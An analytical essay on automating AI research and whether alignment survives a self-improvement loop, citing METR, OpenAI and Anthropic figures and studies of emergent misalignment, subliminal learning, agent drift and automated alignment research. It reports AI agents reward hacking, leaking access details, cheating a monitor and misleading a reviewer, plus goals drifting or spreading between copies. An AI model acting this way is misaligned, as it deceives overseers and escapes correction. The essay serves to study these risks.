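All these systems need an evaluator that can score a candidate without human help, but much of AI research can't be scored this way. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a research question is worth asking or whether to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents make such judgments, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public.

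For each paper, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central research question, six days, $3,000 of language model access, extra computing for experiments, and the open web. The agent couldn't look up the findings because nobody had published them. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated themselves. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

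The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. In Byrnes's terms, the system had some discernment, because the reviewers could tell the work was poor, but their judgement didn't lead the agents to choose better ideas.

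Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the marks were so low that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. The more important limit is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then.

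### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

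By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

The figures on success are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but it is far from independent research.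 The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may have included many of the open-ended ones.

OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

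Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar progression, from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that edit whole files, and then to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. It gives no date for the final stage, in which agents build and train models themselves. According to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March.

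Anthropic estimated this share with its own models, which may have overrated Claude's work. The share of work is also different from the share of progress. If the 26% had taken up 26% of research time and Claude reduced that time to zero, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Claude also helps people with the remaining work, so its total effect could be larger, but the percentage doesn't measure that total effect.

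*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some of Anthropic's other figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is some evidence of improving judgement, although choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a project and completing it.

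### How much faster Anthropic's progress became

METR tried to measure progress directly. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

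The estimate depends on how the tests are analysed. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration could be a return to normal.

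METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80% means four-fifths of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. With AI, it progressed about 1.6 times as fast as that.

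In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speedup far higher, at up to 12 times, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if people did some of their work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole might not speed up by much more than METR found. For example, if half of the research process became 12 times as fast and the other half did not change, the whole process would be about 1.85 times as fast.

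Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

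Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) cites two of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The speedup was given as at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

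METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer, unreleased models, and its confidence interval includes all three values, so 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't necessarily form a rising series. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

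### A growth model with one main number

A useful tool can double the speed of a company's progress once, after which progress continues at the new speed. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the supply of computer hardware stays fixed. Let software quality mean how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. When it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the total must quadruple to make the software twice as good.

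For quality to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast, so:

time for next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for last doubling

The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
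| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

The critical value of *r* is 1, as with *f* + *g* in the model of accumulating knowledge. If *r* stays above 1, the formula eventually gives impossible results. At *r* = 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. Software must have some limit, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but software could improve a great deal first.

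An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because the switch to automated research could itself bring a large jump. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, that only a few dozen top researchers may be behind the biggest advances today. A company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. If this cut the first doubling from 12 months to 1.2 and *r* were 0.5, the next three doublings would take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. Software would become 16 times as good in a year and a half. After that, progress would be slower than before the jump.

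Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that *r* could well be above 1. In later work, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range extends beyond both ends of the table, so we can't currently use the model to tell whether ten doublings would take three years or a thousand.

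Cunningham and colleagues use a related measure, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at about 1 because they estimate that both had been roughly tripling every year. Other researchers' estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year, for the early training of small models, to 10 times a year, for all methods combined. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the ratio would be 2.1. Past research effort also includes a rapidly growing supply of computing for experiments, so the historical ratio may be too high for a world in which hardware stays fixed.

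### Is the loop strong enough now?

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine the present mix of people and AI, in which better software may improve research only a little. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1. The return to research is the ratio they put at about 1. They estimate the last quantity from data on how Epoch Capabilities Index scores rise with training compute, assuming efficiency has the same effect. By their figures, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

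With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

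They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table shows the formula's results for these figures, using both Cunningham and colleagues' chosen estimate of efficiency growth and the highest one they cite. This is a rough sensitivity check because not all the workers in METR's survey were AI researchers.

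| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The most optimistic pair of figures crosses the threshold, and the most cautious pair falls short by a factor of seven. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop wasn't self-sustaining, because crossing the threshold requires extreme values for both uncertain figures. But the calculation isn't precise enough to show how far away the threshold is.

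In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable, the loop's current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the most cautious figure in the table. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

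Naam argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November report, which included models he couldn't have known about, is evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. His other arguments, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, hold up better. OpenAI's data showed that agents could automate only short stretches of research. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, while further acceleration needs ever more computing and money. The same article describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more.

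A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up research considerably while companies keep adding researchers and chips. At a strength of 0.56, a lasting 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. METR's finding therefore doesn't imply a self-sustaining loop. A company could double its pace with AI's help and still slow down if it stopped adding researchers and chips.

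The averages may also hide a recent change. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, but whether the loop has crossed the threshold depends on what the latest points add. In the polls at Anthropic, staff reported a gain of 12 times, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports were accurate, and the newer model were fewer than 4.5 points better, the loop would have crossed the threshold on the central estimates. METR had good reason not to rely on the polls, but a careful measurement of the same quantity would be very useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability improves productivity.

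### Experiments, copies and uneven progress

Even perfect automated researchers would have to wait for experiments. If half of research time is spent waiting for computers, instant thinking and coding would only double the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Better researchers can learn more from each experiment and may be able to replace some large experiments with small ones. But attempts to measure how far skill can replace computing have been inconclusive.

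Computing appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing used to train models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had other uses for it.

Some improvements may also work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. Past improvements seem to have helped large training runs more than small ones, possibly because developers expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods suited to large runs.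 If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

Running more copies won't necessarily solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that using agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems but helps much less with a single very hard one. He finds that the gains from adding agents often shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there are few experiments, and that the way people divide up the work could improve. If he is right, a million automated researchers would contribute far less than they do in the growth models with large jumps, where extra copies count much like extra talent.

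Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics, where they could hardly add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 and were solving famous problems by late 2026. He thinks AI research also contains many easy gains for a persistent system to find. His view seems right for tasks such as making a training routine faster, where a computer can score each attempt. It is less convincing for the kind of work the agents failed at in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. A proof also takes little effort to check, while a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works.

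AI may therefore speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed for training. If AI made one of them need 1,000 times less computing, the total would fall by only about half, and the spurt would end unless AI also began to improve the other process.

The gains could also be narrow. AI systems might become much better at programming, mathematics and improving their own software, but make little progress on work that is hard to score or that depends on new data from the world. That would fit Pope's expectation that AI's gains would be less general than those of human culture. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from far less data, or update their weights after deployment. Progress could then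 spread well beyond the tasks where it began.

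## Whether alignment would survive such a loop

A self-sustaining learning loop would be a sharp left turn only if alignment also failed. Pope accepts that a fast takeoff is possible but expects alignment to mostly survive it. Byrnes agrees with much of Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy but is still mostly pessimistic. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to this dispute, though most cover only a single round of training or a modest collection of notes.

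### Eight alignment techniques and eleven advances

Later in his 2023 essay, Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and he expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine the reward. The advances include better scaling laws, training across many low-memory chips, and calculation with 8-bit numbers. Pope expected that if a developer had learned to use human feedback on models built under the old scaling laws, the method would work about as well under the new ones.

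Pope did expect RETRO, a design in which a model looks up passages in a database, to disrupt settings that developers had tuned for the standard design and to make the system harder to analyse. But he thought ordinary engineering could solve these problems, and he noted that the inventors of these advances hadn't tried to keep them compatible with alignment methods. His main exception was methods that rely on a model's internal structure, since a new design may need new tools. He also proposed picking an alignment technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective, a test that could begin at once.

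The list is good evidence about AI research done so far by people, but most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable, and none lets a model keep learning by itself after release. A loop would also go through many more advances, with less time to repair whatever each one broke. If each advance had a 1% chance of disabling a particular safeguard without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% over eleven advances and 63% over a hundred.

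Pope was more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, since he thought a model's values depend more on its data than on its design. He still considered the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mostly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also argued that alignment techniques already work on models trained on an enormous variety of internet text, so any given part of that text is unlikely to break them. He was less sure about the long-term effects of training each model on the previous one's outputs.

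The argument from internet text depends on the order of training. Models learn from that text in pretraining, and alignment training can then correct what they learned. In a loop, new data could keep arriving after alignment training.

Pope also denied that the human case shows a trained system going wrong after deployment. He argued that people today have the same brain design as ancient humans but learned everything afresh in different surroundings, including a world with contraception, so their different behaviour is not surprising. This is a good answer for a model whose weights stay fixed. But a system that keeps learning after deployment is closer to the modern human, because its new surroundings train it too.

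### Knowing what people want

Beren Millidge went further than Pope in a 2024 post called *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. As Byrnes summarises it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, working out what people want is usually much easier than working out how to achieve it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he strongly opposes making one. An AI that learned human preferences could therefore apply them to plans that nobody can yet carry out, and when it was unsure, it could ask someone or act cautiously.

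Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, had argued the opposite in 2022. A learning loop naturally tests an AI's knowledge but not its values. An AI with a false belief about the strength of steel will see its bridges fall, and those failures will help correct the belief. But if it has the wrong goal, it can fully achieve that goal and nothing will correct it.

Millidge argues convincingly that an AI would know human preferences, and current models can already describe them in great detail. But the argument doesn't show that an AI would keep acting on those preferences once its own discoveries had changed its ideas and options. Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends on whether it would.

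### The story of Ev

Byrnes examines that possibility with a thought experiment about Ev, a demigod who designs human beings. Ev wants each person to pass on their genes as successfully as possible. She can't give people this as an explicit goal, so she gives them drives that lead to it. They dislike pain, enjoy sweet food when hungry, and like novelty and beautiful views, which gets them to explore the land around them. She tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago, and it works.

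When she returns in 2025, her drives are still there, but they no longer produce the behaviour she saw in her tests. The love of sweetness leads people to ice cream, and the love of exploring leads some of them to explore video game worlds indoors. People who dislike the hunger she gave them take Ozempic. People also use contraception, and many countries have too few births to replace their population. Ev's wasps and trees had surprised her before, usually because the climate changed or another species arrived, but humans changed their own circumstances with the same brains she had tested.

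Byrnes sees a pattern in the surprises, with people over time inventing things that satisfy their drives more directly but do less of what the drives were for. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Byrnes worries that artificial friends could soon do this with the drive for companionship, as ice cream did with appetite, and that an AI with human-like social drives could fail in the same way.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think humans have turned out well by evolution's standards, and Byrnes applies their argument to Ev. Humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that whether Ev would be satisfied depends on what she wanted. If people one day replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might not mind, or she might consider it a catastrophe. She would have built the same ancient humans in either case, and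 no test in ancient Africa would have revealed the difference. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too.

The story shows how good behaviour in testing could change later even if the tests were sound, but not how likely that is for AI. A reader objected that developers give models a far more detailed specification, including court judgments, philosophy books and written rules of conduct, than Ev's handful of drives. The reader also expected models to improve gradually, so that developers could correct each one before building the next. Byrnes answered that models had improved until then because people supplied new data and training methods, while humanity improved without outside help. In his view, nobody can settle whether alignment survives a shift to that kind of improvement by observing systems that have not yet gone through it.

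### Would people stay in the loop?

Developers can test an AI in a closed environment, examine its internal workings and supervise it while it runs, none of which Ev did. Byrnes supports testing but doesn't think it can justify high confidence, because nobody can list in advance the ideas that an open-ended learner will have. He says he has observed a great deal of human behaviour and is still radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like. He thinks supervision matters more, because Ev was absent for the whole 100,000 years.

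Some people hope that humans will take part in nearly every step, so that they can state their preferences whenever a discovery creates new options. Byrnes thinks this hope comes from how people use AI today. He argues that models still need people to select the good ideas and build on them, but that people will eventually create systems that do both without human help.

Competition would add to the pressure to skip human review. Suppose each round of research takes an hour of AI work and an hour of human review. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, a round still takes just over an hour, but a company that skipped the review would finish in 36 seconds.

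Byrnes applies the same reasoning to plans for AI to do alignment research. He would accept a forecast that AI tools will make human researchers about 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain would require systems that can run the whole loop by themselves, which are the systems the research is supposed to make safe. He calls plans that rely on such help a "chicken-and-egg error".

Byrnes is less certain about another hope, that an AI would use its new abilities only for the task it was given. Soares has argued that open-ended research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on how developers build the system, and considers the problem neither hopeless nor fine by default.

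### How an agent's goals might change on the job

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 analysis, considers more ordinary systems than Ev's humans, namely AI agents that learn while they work. It describes three ways in which these agents' goals could change.

Developers could lose control over what an agent generalizes from its training. Before release, they can remove exercises that teach bad habits and mix in examples of good conduct. After release, the agent is trained by its job, which nobody chose with alignment in mind. Similarly, people whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. As an early example, the analysis cites researchers who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. One remedy would be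 a short daily session of training in good character.

Goals could also change through reflection. An agent with several values may come to treat them as special cases of one simpler value, which Ngo calls value systematization. His example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. Utilitarianism can lead people to care about animals, but an extreme version could recommend killing everyone to end suffering. An agent might start reflecting because being helpful conflicts with being honest, or because its developers asked it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, encourages the model to examine its values until it endorses them. An agent with persistent memory could keep its conclusions for later sessions.

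Goals could also spread from one copy of a model to another. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post descriptions of them online, which other people used to recreate them. If agents shared a memory, a goal could spread without human help. Alex Mallen, cited in the analysis, argues that this favours the worst goals, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on its values and most other agents don't. The routes can also combine, as when a bad habit from work becomes a goal through reflection and then spreads.

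Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* gives early evidence that teams of AI agents working toward a common goal find better solutions than single agents but are less aligned. This result is about teamwork on a task, and it could occur without any goal spreading between agents.

A new belief can have the same effect as a new goal. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that AI agents are a kind of person, and store that conclusion. The wording of its values would stay the same, but it would apply them very differently. Developers would like to block such beliefs while still letting the agent learn routine facts, such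 as which folder the reports go in, but Herd doubts that they can separate the two neatly. He expects an agent's values to become more consistent as it reflects, but he can't predict what they would end up being.

### When safety training no longer comes last

So far, alignment training has been among the last steps before a model's release, and the weights have then stayed fixed. According to the 2026 analysis, continual learning would end this advantage. Developers now test a model in thousands of scenarios, but the history an agent builds up over months of work is hard to imitate in a test. They also filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, but this would help less if an agent could study the same material later.

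Stephanie Chan raises a similar problem in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave in 2025 and 2026. Many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Now, a company can test one version and release it to everyone. But if it had 10,000 business customers, and each customer's agent learned something every day, it would have 10,000 new versions to test every day.

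How serious this is depends on the form the learning takes. According to the analysis, all the risks it covers are much worse if an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested and if nobody can read what it has learned. Notes in plain language are safer on both counts because people can inspect and delete them, although an agent can also copy them easily. According to the same analysis, companies may keep the least restricted learners for internal use and release tested snapshots. That would reduce the danger to the public, but the systems that can change the most would then be inside the companies, where they might be helping to build the next model.

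The same tools could help with alignment. Supervisors can check a readable memory as well as an agent's actions and reasoning. If an agent misbehaves in an unexpected situation, its developer could correct it without waiting for the next model. An agent that remembers what it did can also explain itself better, if it is honest.

### What one round of training can do

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that narrow training can have broad effects. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the users in the examples explained that they wanted insecure code for a security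 class, the effect disappeared.

This is direct evidence against Pope's expectation that training mostly affects similar behaviour in similar situations. Training on a few thousand examples after the alignment training undid part of it. But the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples and tested only one round. A loop with a flawed verifier might produce similar data on its own if it kept rewarding answers that exploited the flaw.

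Filtering the data may not always help. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. In one test, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Misalignment could also pass through the numbers. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, as they often would when a model trains on its own outputs.

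Later work suggests that this channel is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models, training the students with LoRA add-ons on datasets of 10,000 lists of numbers each. With the most effective size of add-on, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share fell with larger add-ons, and the effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

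The effect also depended on giving the model the instructions it was trained with. One student model, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given those instructions again, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's usual instructions.

A developer that retrains all of a model's weights may therefore have little to fear from this effect. But Nief and colleagues tested harmless preferences, and they couldn't explain the results on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Both lines of research also stopped after one student, so they don't show whether a trait would grow stronger or fade if each student trained the next.

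### Agents that drift as they gain experience

Tests of agents with memory come closer to a loop, because the agent's own past work changes what it does next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared agents before and after they stored lessons from earlier tasks. In one setup, none of the models behaved unsafely without memory, but some did once they could consult records of past successes and failures. The problems included reward hacking, where, for example, a service agent whose notes show that refunds earn high ratings might start offering refunds nobody asked for. The study found that specific incidents in memory could trigger this behaviour, so one misleading success may matter more than the length of the history.

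*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents that had gathered experience only from benign tasks became less safe when they applied it to high-stakes ones, even though their weights never changed. The paper attributes this to experience that focuses on completing tasks. That is plausible, because a memory full of completed tasks contains few examples of when to refuse.

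*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that revise their own setup with matching agents that don't. In its illustrative example, an agent gets feedback on one task and makes a lasting change that helps with it. In a later task, the same change leads the agent to reveal access details unnecessarily, while the unchanged agent keeps them private. The comparison is well designed because it separates the effect of the update from faults the model already had.

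These studies show that what an agent learns for one task can damage its behaviour in another. They mostly compare an agent before and after it learns, so they give less evidence about what happens after many rounds. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tests repeated self-revision more directly. Its agents adapted to the results of their own actions, either alone or in groups where they could imitate one another. Models that began aligned moved quickly toward unaligned behaviour, bad strategies spread through the groups, and alignment training based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

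This experiment resembles a self-sustaining loop more closely than the others do. But it used situations designed to reward rule-breaking repeatedly, so it shows that alignment can erode under such rewards, but not how common such rewards are in real work. It also tests a change in behaviour without the large rise in capability that Soares's claim requires.

Developers can look for drift as it happens. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's skill files before and after each update and scores how much a given trait has changed. In a trial with a working engineering assistant, the highest score came from an update that added instructions for logging in to remote computers and setting up virtual machines. An alert like that would help a supervisor, but a gradual change in values is harder to spot in a file than a new skill.

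### AI systems that repair alignment

Automated research could also strengthen alignment. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported an agent that needed little human help to reduce faults such as flattery and political bias in language models. The next month, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic asked whether models that help build their successors could speed up alignment research just as much.

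*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most thorough answer so far. It covers ten faults, including deception, flattery, invasion of privacy and reward hacking. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model, and shared the results on a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model.

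The scoring discouraged narrow tricks. For each of three to five tests, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed, then multiplied the results together. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its average was 60%. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

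Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on all ten faults. On every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over.

For comparison, twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best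 human proposal at only 20%.

Another experiment is closer to what a loop would need, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix the ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had used that audit to choose between its attempts, so the score probably overstates how well the repair worked. The experiment also tested only one step between models of similar ability, and the repaired Opus did not go on to align a successor.

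A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The monitor caught these attempts partly because the agents wrote their intentions in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

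These results weaken Byrnes's claim that AI can't do much alignment research until it is already dangerous. In the study, AI agents costing about $4 an hour did work that people would otherwise have done. But the agents relied on tests to select which ideas to keep, as Lean is used to check proofs in mathematics. They would have no test to improve against for a fault that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure. Ev had this problem because the behaviour that would have alarmed her did not yet exist when she ran her tests.

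### Damage and repair

The drift experiments measure how learning can damage alignment, and the automated researchers measure how well training can repair it. In a loop, both would happen repeatedly. Suppose each round of learning spoils 2% of an agent's good behaviour and each round of alignment work corrects 10% of its bad behaviour. The share of good behaviour settles at 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%. If alignment work corrected 50%, the share would settle at 96%. If it corrected 10% but ten rounds of learning took place for each round of repair, the share would fall to about a third.

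These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that bad behaviour is as easy to find in a capable system as in a weak one. Soares worried most that an AI might understand the tests and hide its faults to avoid correction. The rate of repair would then fall just as the damage became more serious.

Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even without deception. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days. The researchers also didn't test whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in a capability loop would undergo next. Testing that would take several generations of training, with alignment work between them and a check on each generation that neither the training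 nor the alignment work had used.
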